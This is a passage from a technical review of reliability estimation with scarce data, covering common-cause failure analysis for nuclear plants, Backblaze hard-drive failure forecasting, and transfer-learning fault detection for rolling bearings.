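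In the empirical Bayes method, analysts estimate a and b from how much the recorded rates vary. Pandey, in *Statistical Analysis of Common Cause Failure Data*, a report for the Canadian nuclear regulator, demonstrates this on eight components. The fitted prior is worth only 0.9 failures in 0.75 million hours, because the components' rates differ so much. Five of the eight are enough to see the effect:

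| Component | Failures | Million hours | Own rate per million hours | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 236.9 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 157 | 115.9 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 7 | 1.7 | 4.14 | 3.24 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 |

Pooling barely changes the estimates for components with long records, and it lowers the high estimate for component 6, which is based on seven failures. Components 7 and 8 never failed, and component 8 gets the higher estimate because it ran for half as long as component 7. The 3/n rule, applied to component 8's record alone, gives a 95% upper bound of 5.4 failures per million hours. The pooled bound is 2.2, and the difference comes entirely from assuming that component 8 resembles the other seven.

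### A plant unlike the rest

Pooling assumes that, before seeing a plant's record, an analyst has no reason to expect its failure rate to be higher or lower than the others. Suppose one plant draws cooling water full of sand, which wears out its pumps. They fail 20 times per million hours, so in 200,000 hours the plant would have about 4 failures. With the same industry prior, the pooled estimate is 6 failures in 1,200,000 hours, or 5 per million, a quarter of the true rate. Even after a million hours and 20 failures, the estimate would reach only 11 per million.

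The prior can give some warning of this. A plant like the rest would have only about a 1 in 300 chance of four or more failures in 200,000 hours, so an analyst who saw four should look for a cause before pooling. But about a quarter of such sandy plants would have two or fewer failures by chance. Those counts would not clearly indicate a problem, so the analyst would need to know about the sand from another source.

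If analysts know how water differs between plants, they can pool only plants with similar water, but they then have fewer failures to pool. Pooling raises the estimated failure rate of a plant that is better than average, which may lead its owner to spend money on pumps that need no attention.

### When one cause disables several parts

A plant has several identical pumps or generators so that a safety system still works when one fails. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables two or more of them. For instance, a mechanic might fit the wrong seal to every pump.

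Common-cause failures are rare, but they can dominate the risk. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (Picoco and Rychkov, 2024) uses US data for a group of four emergency diesel generators, each averaging 1.18 failures per thousand running hours. A generator therefore has a 2.8% chance of failing within 24 hours. If the four failed independently and nobody repaired them, the chance of losing all four in that time would be about 1 in 1.6 million. But in the same data, 0.154% of failure events disable all four through a common cause, which raises the chance to about 1 in 6,000.

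That 0.154% is an alpha factor, the share of a group's failure events in which a given number of parts fail. Estimating it requires a count of single failures as well as common-cause failures. If operators don't report some single failures, the alpha factors for multiple failures are too high.

To find common-cause failures, analysts search the failure reports for events that meet the NRC's four criteria. At least two components must have failed, be degraded, or have a defect that would have made them fail if needed. The failures must occur close enough together that the system might not perform its task. They must share a single cause and be linked by a mechanism, such as common maintenance. Each failure must also fall within the component's defined boundary, so the loss of a pump's external power supply, for example, doesn't count as a pump failure.

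*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes the checks on this work. Two data analysts review every event, a risk analyst compares the results with experience from plant risk assessments, and outside experts, usually from industry groups, do a final review. Analysts may still interpret the same report differently. Suppose two of three pumps failed and the third was degraded. If an analyst thinks the third had a 10% chance of failing when needed, the database counts 0.9 of a double failure and 0.1 of a triple one. If another analyst puts that chance at 30%, the event adds 0.3 to the count of triple failures instead of 0.1.

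### From three pumps to two

Even nationwide counts are small. For 1995 to 2005, the NRC's analysts had 321 common-cause events in groups of 2 to 16 components, and the whole group failed in only 32 of them. Analysts would discard most of this data if they used only events from groups of the same size as their own plant's, so they convert events from one group size to another, which they call mapping.

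Mapping to a smaller group takes only counting. Say two of three pumps failed at one plant, and an analyst wants to know what the same event would have done at a plant with two pumps. The method treats the two pumps as a random choice from the three. There are three possible pairs, and only one contains both failed pumps. The event therefore counts as one-third of a double failure, and as two-thirds of a single failure because each of the other pairs contains one failed pump. If all three pumps had failed, the event would count as one full double failure. In general, when k of n components fail, the chance that a random group of m contains exactly r failed ones is

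C(k, r) · C(n − k, m − r) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. In one of Pandey's examples, six valves in a group of 16 failed together. Mapped to a group of four, this counts as 0.008 of a failure of all four valves and 0.11 of a failure of three.

The formula assumes that every combination of parts was equally likely to fail. If a leak flooded the room that held two of the three pumps, the right estimate depends on the smaller plant's layout. One-third is too low if both of its pumps are in one room, because a similar leak would disable both, and too high if they are in separate rooms.

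### From two pumps to three

When both pumps fail at a two-pump plant, the record can't show whether a third would have failed too. The NRC's guidance deals with this by adding a parameter, ρ, the probability that the cause would also have disabled an added pump. Write P(k, m) for the number of events in which k of m pumps fail. The guidance then gives

P(1, 3) = (3/2)(1 − ρ) · P(1, 2)

P(2, 3) = ρ · P(1, 2) + (1 − ρ) · P(2, 2)

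P(3, 3) = ρ · P(2, 2).

A double failure becomes a triple failure with probability ρ and otherwise stays double. The factor of 3/2 allows for events that nobody at the two-pump plant could have observed because they would have disabled only the added pump. In a group of four, a double failure becomes a total failure only if two more pumps fail, so it counts as ρ² of a total failure.

The choice of ρ can therefore change the result greatly. The NRC's analysts originally capped ρ at 0.85, then decided in their 2003 update that this was very conservative and reduced the cap to 0.50. At ρ = 0.85, one double failure adds 0.72 of a total failure to the record for groups of four. At 0.50 it adds 0.25, and at 0.2, the value Pandey uses, it adds only 0.04.

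Analysts can't estimate ρ from pairs because they usually class single failures as independent, so every recorded common-cause event in a pair has exactly two failures, whatever ρ is. Ma and colleagues propose estimating ρ from larger groups instead, which assumes that a cause spreads in the same way in larger groups as in pairs.

The rule also applies the same ρ to every added part, independently of the others. A cause that is certain to disable every part breaks this assumption, so the guidance maps such events as total failures in a group of any size. Analysts coded only three events this way between 1997 and 2015.

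Pandey's records from groups of four valves show that the assumption can fail in less extreme cases too. They contain two double failures, ten triple failures and one failure of all four. With ρ at 0.2, double failures should be six times as common as triple ones. Raising ρ to about 0.88 would give the right ratio of double to triple failures, but would also predict about 19 failures of all four. No single value comes close to fitting all three counts. The counts include degraded valves, which may explain part of the pattern. Pandey considers it unreasonable to use one ρ for all group sizes and events. He describes a method by the reliability researcher Vaurio that uses a different parameter for each step up in size. Vaurio calculates these parameters from alpha factors, so the method relies less on expert judgement, but it requires alpha factors for the larger group, where the data are scarce.

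### How much the rules change the answer

Pandey estimated how often all four valves would fail to open, using five combinations of mapping and pooling. Exposure here is the number of months for which each group was in service, added up over all groups:

| Method | Total failures per 10,000 group-months |
|---|---|
| Groups of four only | 2.7 |
| All groups, mapped to four | 0.6 |
| Groups of four only, with pooling | 4.7 |
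| Mapped, with a separate prior for each number of failed valves | 2.3 |
| Mapped, with one prior for all | 3.6 |

The highest estimate is almost eight times the lowest. The figure of 2.7 comes from a single event in 3,672 group-months. Mapping the other groups adds 13,392 group-months but only 0.05 of a total failure, so the estimate falls sharply. If groups of four are more prone to total failure than the others, the lower estimate is too low, and one event is too little data to rule that out.

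The NRC's analysts also had doubts about mapping total failures upwards. Pairs supplied 25 of the 32 total failures between 1995 and 2005. With ρ at 0.50, these would add about six total failures to the record for groups of four, in which analysts had seen only two. A 2010 NRC paper instead fitted a curve to the share of events that were total failures at each group size. Ma and colleagues think the aim was to avoid adding too many artificial total failures. But the curve did little to solve the problem, since it also gives about six total failures for groups of four, and it gives only 18 for pairs, compared with the 25 recorded. When Ma and colleagues applied a similar method to failures caused by the environment, the fitted probability became negative for large groups and they had to adjust the curve by hand.

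Ma and colleagues also question the published formulas for mapping a pair to a group of four. Some events in the larger group would disable only the two parts that the pair lacks, and they argue that the NRC's formula for double failures handles these events wrongly. Their version counts a double failure in a pair as 6/5 · (1 − ρ)² of a double failure in the larger group, while the NRC's omits the 6/5. The NRC's formula also gives more weight to single failures, so the two formulas agree if single and double failures occur in the proportion that the model predicts. They differ when analysts map only the double failures, as Pandey did. With ρ at 0.2, Pandey's one double failure in a pair counts as 0.64 by the NRC's formula and 0.77 by the proposed one.

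A gap in the records may have a larger effect. The database doesn't give the size of the group in which each single failure occurred, so the software uses the average size of the groups with common-cause failures. This average is probably too high, because larger groups have more parts that could fail together. The software would then assign too few single failures to a group of any given size, making common-cause failures look more frequent than they are.

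Combining all causes also hides large differences between them. In the 1997–2015 data, both parts of a pair failed in 7.0% of failure events with an environmental cause, 1.9% of those with a human cause and 0.5% of those with other or unknown causes. The plant with sandy water would do better to use the 7.0% figure than an average. Ma and colleagues also report that alpha factors differ considerably between types of component, and Atwood recommends analysing each type separately. But splitting the data by both cause and type would leave very little data in each group, and the "other or unknown" category already has only nine common-cause events.

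Analysts also have to choose how far back the data should go. Common-cause failures became much less frequent after 1980, so the NRC's analysts moved the start of their data from 1980 to 1985, then to 1991 and finally to 1997. The later start dates made the data more like present plants but discarded many recorded failures. The industry prior for a double failure in a pair was 4.7% with data from 1980 to 1995, and 2.6% with data from 1991 to 2007. Ma and colleagues found that the software was still using a 2005 prior of 4.1%, although the yearly reports had included the newer figure since the 2007 update.

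An outdated prior does little harm when equipment is well documented. The records of motor-driven pumps failing to start contain about 462 failure events when adjusted to pairs, including 7.25 double failures. The old prior is equivalent to only 0.43 double failures in 10.7 events, so it raises the estimate from 1.57% to 1.62%. But if a component had only ten failure events, none of them double, the estimate would be 2.1%, and nearly all of it would come from the prior.

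### Digital controls with almost no failures

Many US plants are replacing analog control and protection systems with digital ones, which have few recorded failures to pool or to adapt from one plant to another. Redundancy also helps less with software. If four computers run the same program and receive the same readings, an error that stops one from shutting down the reactor is likely to stop all four.

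According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), there is no consensus on how to estimate the reliability of this software. In its 2021 guidance, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, proposed avoiding the estimate. Analysts would instead assume that the whole digital system fails whenever it is needed, and calculate how much this would increase the frequency of damage to the reactor core. Suppose a plant needs its protection system once in ten years, and a separate backup without software fails once in 1,000 demands. Even if the digital system never worked, both would fail together once in 10,000 years. If that frequency is acceptable, analysts don't need to know how often the software fails.

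This calculation is safe as long as the backup is independent, but it leaves out the benefit of good software. In the example, software that failed once in 1,000 demands would reduce the frequency of losing both systems to once in 10 million years. Bao and colleagues argue that the calculation therefore underestimates how much going digital improves safety, and that plants may pay for additional, different equipment to guard against failures that barely affect the risk.

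To estimate such figures, Bao and colleagues first trace how the digital parts interact, looking for commands that would be unsafe if given, omitted or mistimed. They then estimate the probability of each software failure, using a method that classifies software defects by type when defect data are plentiful, and one that combines Bayesian statistics with techniques for estimating human error when they are scarce. In their case study, they estimate that a common-cause software failure is quite unlikely and that core damage is much less likely than with analog systems. Service records can't yet confirm this, because a plant that needs its protection system once in ten years would take 10,000 years to supply 1,000 demands. Test demands accumulate much faster, but they help only if they represent the conditions in which the system would be needed.

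## Hard drives: predicting failures of models with little history

Backblaze, which stores customers' data, recorded about twelve hard-drive failures a day in 2025, whereas a nuclear plant's digital protection system might have to run for thousands of years to show how reliable it is. Backblaze publishes daily records of its drives, so researchers can use older drives to forecast the failures of a newly bought model and check the forecast within a year.

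Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, analyse 504,624 drives of 99 drive models (products such as Seagate's 12-terabyte ST12000NM001G). The drives ran for about 2 million drive-years and had 31,881 failures. For each year from 2018 to 2026 (only the first half of 2026), Amer and Long fit statistical models to the earlier records and compare the forecasts with that year's failures. They also used these nine years to choose among versions of their method, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

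### Daily records and what counts as a failure

Backblaze saved its first daily snapshot on 10 April 2013, according to its *10 Stories From 10 Years of Drive Stats Data*. Each day's file has one row for every working drive, listing its serial number, model, capacity and whether it failed. The row also includes readings from SMART, a monitoring system built into hard drives that reports data such as temperature, hours of running and the number of damaged sectors.

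Working drives get a row too, so the number of rows gives the exposure in drive-days. StorageNewsletter (2023) explains that dividing failures by the number of drives works for a fixed set of drives, but drives enter and leave a data centre every day. Backblaze therefore divides by drive-days. Its lifetime table for mid-2026 has 21,609 failures in 558 million drive-days, a failure rate of 1.41% a year.

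In *What Can One Billion Hours of Spinning Hard Drives Tell Us*, Budman counts a drive as failed if it will not start or connect, will not stay synchronised with the other drives in its group, or has SMART readings that exceed Backblaze's thresholds. A drive counted as failed only because of its SMART readings may still work.

Another 120,377 drives left the records without failing. Most left in batches of twenty or more of the same model on one day, and the records don't give the reasons. Amer and Long treat these drives as censored, which is correct only if they were no closer to failure than the drives that stayed. This is doubtful for the drives that left in smaller numbers, because 32% of them had a SMART warning, compared with 9.5% of those still in service. Counting all 3,420 of these drives as failures would raise the estimated failure rate at age five by 11%. Also counting the drives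 in 42 batches with unusually many warnings would raise it by 22%. If Backblaze retired a whole drive model early because it was failing, the records would also lack data on how badly it wore out.

### Differences between drive models

Amer and Long's basic method gives a drive of age *a* the failure rate

Z · (c₁ · a^(β₁ − 1) + c₂ · a^(β₂ − 1)).

Each term in the brackets is a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate is a power of age. The fitted β₁ is 0.28, so the first term falls with age and represents early failures. The fitted β₂ is 1.57, so the second term rises with age and represents wear-out. Together they make a bathtub curve, which all drive models share. The multiplier Z raises or lowers the whole curve for each drive model. Among models with at least 500 drive-years, the largest Z is about 95 times the smallest.

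To compare forecasts, Amer and Long add up the logarithms of the probabilities each forecast gave to the failure counts that occurred. One extra point means the forecast gave the actual counts about 2.7 times the probability. Letting drive models differ from a shared curve gained 2,569 points over the nine years, while replacing a single Weibull curve with the two-part curve gained 603. The 603-point gain is 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the data don't clearly show that the second part of the curve improves forecasts.

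Forecasts that ignored each drive's model also predicted about 30% too many failures, because the failure-prone models of Backblaze's early years dominated the records used to fit the forecasts.

A bathtub curve with fixed constants did much worse, predicting 2.4 times the failures that occurred. Simulations of storage systems, including Amer and Long's own earlier ones, have used this curve for any drive. It has the right general shape, but its failure rate rises far too steeply as drives wear out. Its constants imply a rate of about 4.4% a year at age five and 13% at age ten, while Amer and Long estimate 2.1% and 3.1% for an average drive model in Backblaze's fleet.

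### Good years and bad years

If a forecast is calibrated, about 95% of its 95% ranges contain the actual count. Amer and Long checked this on 169 yearly failure counts for drive models that already had at least 20 recorded failures. When the method treated each drive model's failure rate as fixed from year to year, only 44% of the counts fell inside their 95% ranges. About a quarter fell below the ranges and 30% fell above them.

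Among Seagate ST3000DM001 drives between one and two years old, the failure rate rose from 6 per 100 drive-years in spring 2013 to 61 in summer 2014, then fell to 28 in early 2015. The drives were in the same age range each time, so wear-out alone can't explain the swing. The records don't include production batches or firmware versions, which might identify the cause.

Amer and Long therefore added two random multipliers, one shared by the whole fleet in a given year and one shared by all drives of the same model in that year. For a drive model expected to have 100 failures, the 95% range is about 80 to 120 if each drive fails independently, and roughly 35 to 200 with the yearly variation they estimate for a model of this size. The new ranges contained 92% of the 169 counts.

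The fleet had 4,192 drive failures in 2023. The first method gave a range of 2,765 to 3,076. The second method's range, 1,714 to 6,842, included the actual number and better reflected the uncertainty, but its width makes it less useful for ordering spare drives.

### The starting estimate for a new drive model

A drive model with no failures of its own still needs a value of Z. Amer and Long estimate it from four attributes, using the other drive models to work out what each attribute is worth. The starting point is an 8-terabyte Seagate drive without helium, introduced at the start of 2018, for which Z is 1:

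| Attribute | Multiply the failure rate by |
|---|---|
| Each doubling of capacity | 0.37 |
| Made by HGST | 0.20 |
| Made by Toshiba | 0.35 |
| Made by Western Digital | 0.46 |
| Each later year of introduction | 1.08 |
| Filled with helium | 1.59 |

The last two effects are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. For the ST12000NM001G, a helium-filled 12-terabyte Seagate drive introduced in 2020, the factors for capacity, year and helium give an estimated Z of 0.555 × 1.21 × 1.59, or about 1.07. The model had 717 failures among 13,873 drives, which put its actual Z at 0.21. The estimate was about five times the actual value, even though the factors were fitted to all the data, including those failures.

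Such errors are expected because drive models with the same attributes can have very different failure rates. The fitted distribution puts 95% of these rates between about a twentieth of the starting estimate and 3.3 times it. Amer and Long update the estimate by pooling it with the drive model's own record, as nuclear analysts do. Because the spread is wide, their prior has only as much weight as about 1.3 observed failures. Once a drive model has run long enough that 13 failures would be expected from the starting estimate, its own record has over 90% of the weight.

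### How the forecasts for new models did

Forty-seven drive models entered the fleet during the nine test years. Without using any of their failure data, the method predicted 769 failures in total for their first calendar years, but 126 occurred. Two Seagate models introduced in 2020, one of them the ST12000NM001G, account for most of the excess, with 587 failures predicted and 43 observed. Excluding 2020, the method still predicted more than twice as many failures as occurred (158 versus 71).

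The attributes did help in one comparison, where using them scored about 800 points better than starting every new drive model at the same average Z. But applying the whole fleet's failure rate from the previous year to every model scored about 450 points better still. A manager who needed one number for each new model would therefore have done better with the fleet rate than with the more detailed transfer, although much of this result may come from two drive models in one year.

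A likely reason is that the method treats each drive model as one example, so a failure-prone model with few drives counts as much as a reliable one with 40,000. In Backblaze's fleet, the models with the most running time tend to fail less than their attributes predict, with an average Z about 24% below the starting estimate. This pattern would arise if Backblaze tested new models and bought more of the reliable ones, but the records don't show how it decided what to buy.

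The starting estimate was more useful as a range than as a single number. When Amer and Long scored its whole distribution of possible failure rates instead of the average, it beat every other forecast for new models, including the fleet's previous rate. Its 95% ranges contained 94% of the 47 failure counts, but this is a weak test because the new models averaged fewer than three failures each, so a range from zero to a few failures would contain most counts.

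Even drives with the same part number can fail at different rates. Backblaze has 26,685 drives labelled WDC WUH721816ALE6L4 and 624 with the same label but without "WDC". The first group failed at 0.53% a year and the second at 4.66%. These rates aren't adjusted for age or date, and the second is based on only 22 failures, but the gap is large enough that a buyer should be careful about applying one batch's record to another.

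### Giving each drive model its own wear-out

The basic method takes the shape of a new drive model's age curve entirely from other models. This shape fits only about half of the twelve models with the most failures. Several of the rest had few failures for years and then many. The obvious fix is to let β₂ vary by drive model, so that some can wear out more suddenly.

The first version predicted 4,471,820 failures for 2019, compared with 2,048 observed. Nearly all the predicted failures were of one Toshiba model introduced in 2018, which had only eight failures in the training data and nine in 2019. From those eight failures, the method estimated a β₂ of 12, at which the wear-out rate increases about 2,000-fold when a drive's age doubles. The forecast could exceed the number of drives because it multiplied this rate by the time the drives actually ran.

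Amer and Long then tried three versions that pull each drive model's β₂ towards a value based on the other models. Over the nine years combined, the median forecasts from these three versions were 50% to 73% too high, while those from the version with a shared β₂ and yearly variation were 4% too low. Five drive models account for 83% of the excess in the version that Amer and Long examined in most detail. For 2024, that version's median forecast for the same Toshiba model was 2,018 failures, but 415 drives failed.

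Amer and Long say they have not established the cause, but they report several clues. Backblaze usually buys a drive model over a year or two, so the model's drives all age together, and a bad year looks much like the start of wear-out. If no drive of a model has run for more than four years, quite different values of β₂ can also fit its record about equally well. Forecasts were still 70% too high in a version that used a model's own β₂ only up to the oldest age on record, so extending the curve to ages the model has not reached does not seem to fully explain the error.

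In the version examined in most detail, the curves fitted to data through 2023 implied about 7,300 failures for 2023 if every drive model had an average year. There were 4,192, and the fit made up the difference by treating 2023 as an unusually good year for many models. The forecast for 2024 did not assume another good year, so its median was 9,114 failures, about twice the actual number. This accounts for the excess arithmetically, but it doesn't explain why the fitted curves were so steep.

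All three versions had better log scores than the one with a shared β₂, by about 190 to 225 points. The log score rewards the probability a forecast gave to the counts that occurred, so a forecast can score well even if its median is far too high. An engineer who chose a method by this score alone would have ordered far too many spare drives.

### Ranking drives and counting failures

For drives already in service, SMART readings provide information that a drive's model and age don't. Amer and Long say a drive has a warning once any of five readings, such as the number of damaged sectors replaced with spares, has risen above zero. On 1 January of each year from 2018 to 2025, about 7% of drives had a warning, and those drives accounted for 42% of the year's failures.

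A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one drive that failed and one that did not, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the forecast gave the failed drive the higher risk, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are Amer and Long's results for one-year forecasts:

| Forecast based on | AUC | Share of failures in the riskiest tenth of drives | Predicted failures / actual failures |
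|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet's failure rate in the previous year | 0.50 | 10% | 1.03 |
| Drive model and age | 0.64 | 19% | 1.05 |
| Drive model, age and SMART warning | 0.73 | 44% | 1.03 |
| Boosted trees with full SMART record | 0.74 | 47% | 1.19 |

Warnings improve the ranking because they distinguish between drives of the same model and similar age, which otherwise get nearly the same risk. Within a single large drive model, the forecast from model and age had an average AUC of only 0.52 to 0.56. But part of the improvement comes from Backblaze's policy, because the company removes drives based on these readings and records the removals as failures. The warnings might predict failures less well at a company that ran drives until they stopped.

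A warning also means different things for different manufacturers. Two of the five readings rise above zero almost only on Seagate drives. The forecast that used warnings lowered the risk of every drive without a warning by the same factor. This was too large a reduction for Toshiba drives, because fewer of them ever show a warning. That forecast predicted 2,774 Toshiba failures and the forecast without warnings predicted 3,523, while 3,516 occurred.

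The boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, gave the best probabilities for individual drives but predicted 19% too many failures in total. The AUC doesn't measure this error because it depends only on how the drives are ranked. Multiplying every probability by 1.19 would raise the predicted total by 19% without changing the AUC.

SMART readings show which drives are in worse condition than others on a given day. The total number of failures also depends on whether the coming year is good or bad for the whole fleet, which the trees could not learn from past readings. They predicted more than twice the actual failures for 2018 and 2020, but 18% too few for 2019. A forecast using the fleet's previous failure rate came within 3% overall, largely because its errors cancelled out. In a typical single year, both forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.4. A manager could use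 the trees to decide which drives to inspect, but they would be no better than the previous rate for estimating how many replacements to buy.

### Drives older than eight years

Backblaze's records include more than 30,000 failures, but these are little help in predicting failures at ages that few drives have reached. Only 2% of the running time in the records comes from drives over eight years old. Drives over ten years old account for 147 drive-years and no failures, because Backblaze usually retires drives before that age.

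To forecast survival at such ages, Amer and Long have to assume how much of the past change in failure rates came from ageing and how much from the date. In one of their fits, the failure rate rises slowly with age and has no trend over calendar time. In another, it rises faster with age, but this is offset by a fleet-wide fall of about four-fifths between 2013 and 2026, mostly before 2020. Both fits forecast reasonably well up to three years ahead. For one 12-terabyte Seagate model, the chance that a new drive survives five years is between 90% and 94%, whichever fit they use and whether or not the fall continues. The chance that it survives fifteen years ranges from 52% to 79%, depending on those assumptions.

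Buying more drives in the same way would not settle the question, because drives bought together reach each age at about the same date. To compare drives of different ages on the same date, Amer and Long would need drives of the same model installed in widely separated years. Backblaze has little reason to install an old model years later, because newer models hold more data.

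## Bearings and refrigerators: detecting faults in a machine that has never failed

Backblaze could check its forecasts for a new drive model within a year because some of the drives soon failed. But the owner of one new machine may have only recordings of it running normally. One way to build an alarm for such a machine is to use fault data from a similar machine that has already failed. Researchers usually test this idea on rolling bearings, which support a spinning shaft.

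A bearing has an inner ring, an outer ring, balls or rollers between them, and a cage that keeps the balls apart. Bearings are among the parts of rotating machinery that fail most often, and a laboratory can run one to failure in about an hour. A pit in one of the rings causes an impact each time a ball passes over it, and engineers can calculate how often from the bearing's dimensions and speed.

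*Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (Wang, Li and Shi, 2026) uses recordings of two types of bearing that other researchers had run to failure on the same rig. The source bearing lasted 17 minutes, and six of the ten rivets in its cage broke. The target bearing had a lighter load and ran for 62 minutes. It also developed a fault, but the model's training data from the target covered only normal running, so the researchers could test the model on the fault.

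### Labelling the source bearing

The recordings had no labels, so the researchers first had to mark where the source's fault began. They used a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. For each short stretch of the recording they calculated r, the root-mean-square strength of the vibration, and smoothed it:

z_t = λ · r_t + (1 − λ) · z_(t−1).

They set λ to 0.3, so the newest reading makes up 30% of the smoothed value z and older readings gradually lose influence. The chart signals a fault when z exceeds a limit based on an initial normal period. With their settings, the limit settles at about 1.5 standard deviations of r above its normal average. Every reading after the first crossing counts as faulty.

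This rule makes an early false alarm very damaging. The source's fault began 32 seconds into the 40-second stretch analysed. One vibration channel crossed its limit 0.75 seconds after the fault began, and another crossed 3.25 seconds after. The remaining channel crossed its limit 1.25 seconds into the stretch, so the rule would have labelled nearly all the normal running as faulty. The researchers therefore checked the flagged stretches by hand. This takes less work than labelling the whole recording, but it still requires someone who can recognise the fault.

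They then cut the recording into overlapping 0.05-second windows and labelled each window with the bearing's state two seconds later, so that the model could warn of a fault before it appeared.

### Features that hide which bearing they came from

A detector trained only on the source may learn peculiarities of that bearing along with the signs of a fault. Domain-adversarial training is a way to remove these peculiarities using three neural networks. The feature extractor converts each window into a list of numbers called features. The label predictor uses these features to estimate the probability of a fault, and the domain classifier uses them to estimate which bearing the window came from.

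Training makes the domain classifier better at telling the bearings apart, and at the same time changes the extractor to make this harder. Ren, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Global–focal Adaptation with Information Separation for Noise-robust Transfer Fault Diagnosis*, describe the component responsible, a gradient reversal layer. It passes features forward to the domain classifier unchanged, but reverses the sign of the corrections that come back to the extractor. A correction that would have made the bearings easier to distinguish therefore makes them harder to distinguish. The quantity that training optimises is

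L_y − α · L_d,

where L_y is the label predictor's error on the source, L_d is the domain classifier's error and α sets the balance between them. The extractor and label predictor minimise this quantity, while the domain classifier maximises it by reducing its own error.

Wang and colleagues add a more direct penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a measure of how similar two sets of features f and g are:

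k(f, g) = exp(−‖f − g‖² / 2s²),

where s sets the distance over which similarity fades. Identical features have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity near 0. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the source, plus the average within the target, minus twice the average between them. It is zero only if the features of both bearings have the same distribution.

### How alignment can erase the faults

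Both methods compare all of the source's windows with all of the target's, but only the source has faults. Suppose there are 100 windows from each bearing, and a single feature places them on a scale from smooth to rough:

| | Smooth end | Rough end |
|---|---|---|
| Source bearing | 80 normal windows | 20 faulty windows |
| Target bearing | 100 normal windows | None |

The normal windows already match, but the two rows still differ because only the source has windows at the rough end. The domain classifier can therefore identify any window there as coming from the source. The discrepancy is also above zero. If the ends are 3 units apart and s is 1, the squared discrepancy is 0.08. Training can't put target faults into the empty cell, so it can make the rows match only by moving the 20 faulty source windows to the smooth end. Those windows would then have the same features as the target's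 normal windows, and the label predictor could no longer distinguish the two.

The label predictor's error on the source works against this, because it rises when faulty and normal windows merge. Wang and colleagues assume that the networks are flexible enough and classify all the source windows and normal target windows correctly. They prove that the best outcome, where the domain classifier's error is highest, occurs when the normal windows of the two bearings coincide and the source's faults stay separate. With 20% of the source windows faulty, this error reaches 1.24, compared with 1.39 if the bearings were indistinguishable. The discrepancy also stays above zero, so an engineer who sees it fall to zero during training should suspect that the faults have merged with the normal data.

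Something similar can happen when training removes information about operating conditions such as speed and load. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, point out that a fault can itself change these conditions, so removing every trace of them may also remove some evidence of the fault. Their method introduces the adversarial training gradually and keeps some information about the conditions.

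### What normal data can and cannot control

Even after a good alignment, some of the target's normal windows may fall on the faulty side of a boundary learned from the source. Wang and colleagues therefore add a term that anchors the target's normal data:

L_anchor = −(1/N) · Σ ln(1 − p_i),

where p_i is the fault probability that the model gives to the i-th of N normal target windows. The term grows when the model gives a high fault probability to a window known to be normal.

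This limits false alarms. If the alarm threshold is a probability of 0.5, each false alarm adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the sum. The share of these windows that raise a false alarm therefore can't exceed L_anchor/0.69, which is about 1% if L_anchor is 0.007. The guarantee covers only the windows used for adaptation. Extending it to later windows would require testing on separate normal data, or assuming that the machine's normal behaviour will not change.

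No comparable limit exists for missed faults. As with the ship-system detector PREVENT, counting them requires faulty data from the target. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an anchor term of almost zero, and only the source's faults prevent training from producing such a detector. Suppose two new machines vibrate identically while healthy. One later breaks its bearing cage, as the source did, and the other cracks an inner ring. Their training data are the same, so the method produces the same detector for both, whether or not it can recognise the cracked ring. Collecting more normal data from the second machine would not reveal the problem.

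### Results on the second bearing

The researchers used the last 40 seconds of the target's recording. They adapted the model on the first 8 seconds and tested it on the rest, with the fault starting at 20 seconds. These are averages over five training runs, along with the result of raising an alarm on every window:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 100% | 50% | 0.66 |
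| Discrepancy penalty | 96% | 52% | 0.67 |
| Adversarial training | 92% | 73% | 0.81 |
| Adversarial training and discrepancy penalty | 92% | 74% | 0.82 |
| Both, with the anchor term | 99.97% | 71% | 0.83 |
| Alarm on every window | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |

The anchor term nearly eliminated false alarms and slightly reduced recall, as the theory predicts. The F-score changed by only 0.01, which is less than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that the anchor is worth using if a false alarm is more than about half as serious as a missed faulty window.

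The anchor would matter more on a real machine, because faults there are far rarer than in this test, where two-thirds of the windows were faulty. The figures imply that about 13% of normal windows raised a false alarm without the anchor and about 0.04% with it. If one window in 10,000 were faulty and these rates held, precision would be below 0.1% without the anchor and about 14% with it. But the 0.04% comes from only ten seconds of normal running, far too little to establish a false-alarm rate for a machine that runs for years.

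The recall figure is also weak evidence of early warning. The fault starts at 20 seconds, but windows are labelled faulty from 18 seconds onwards because the labels include faults up to two seconds ahead. Only about a tenth of the windows labelled faulty come from before the fault. A detector that recognised every existing fault but predicted none would have a recall of about 90%, so a recall of 71% does not show that any alarm came early. The paper doesn't report the time of the first alarm.

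The experiment has one source bearing and one target bearing, which ran at the same speed on the same rig. The recordings come from a collection on cage failures, so both bearings probably failed in much the same way. The normal data for adaptation came from the last minute of the target's run and ended 12 seconds before the fault. The owner of a new machine would have to adapt the model long before any fault, and normal wear could then change the vibration.

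The researchers also added artificial noise to the target's recordings. When the noise consisted of steady tones like those from shafts and gears, the methods without the anchor raised alarms on nearly every window, with a precision of 26% to 30%. The anchor increased precision to between 37% and 48%, because the model had learned that normal windows from this machine contained the tones. But the anchor depends on clean normal data, and in one test with very heavy random noise, the anchored method had an F-score of 0.71, compared with 0.79 for adversarial training alone.

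### When the source has not failed either

A fleet may have one machine with a long record and another that is new, neither with a recorded fault. In *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, Sun and Fink (2025) train a neural network to reconstruct the older machine's normal readings, as Alcarria and colleagues did for a satellite. They then adapt the network with a small amount of normal data from the new machine, and keep adapting it while that machine runs.

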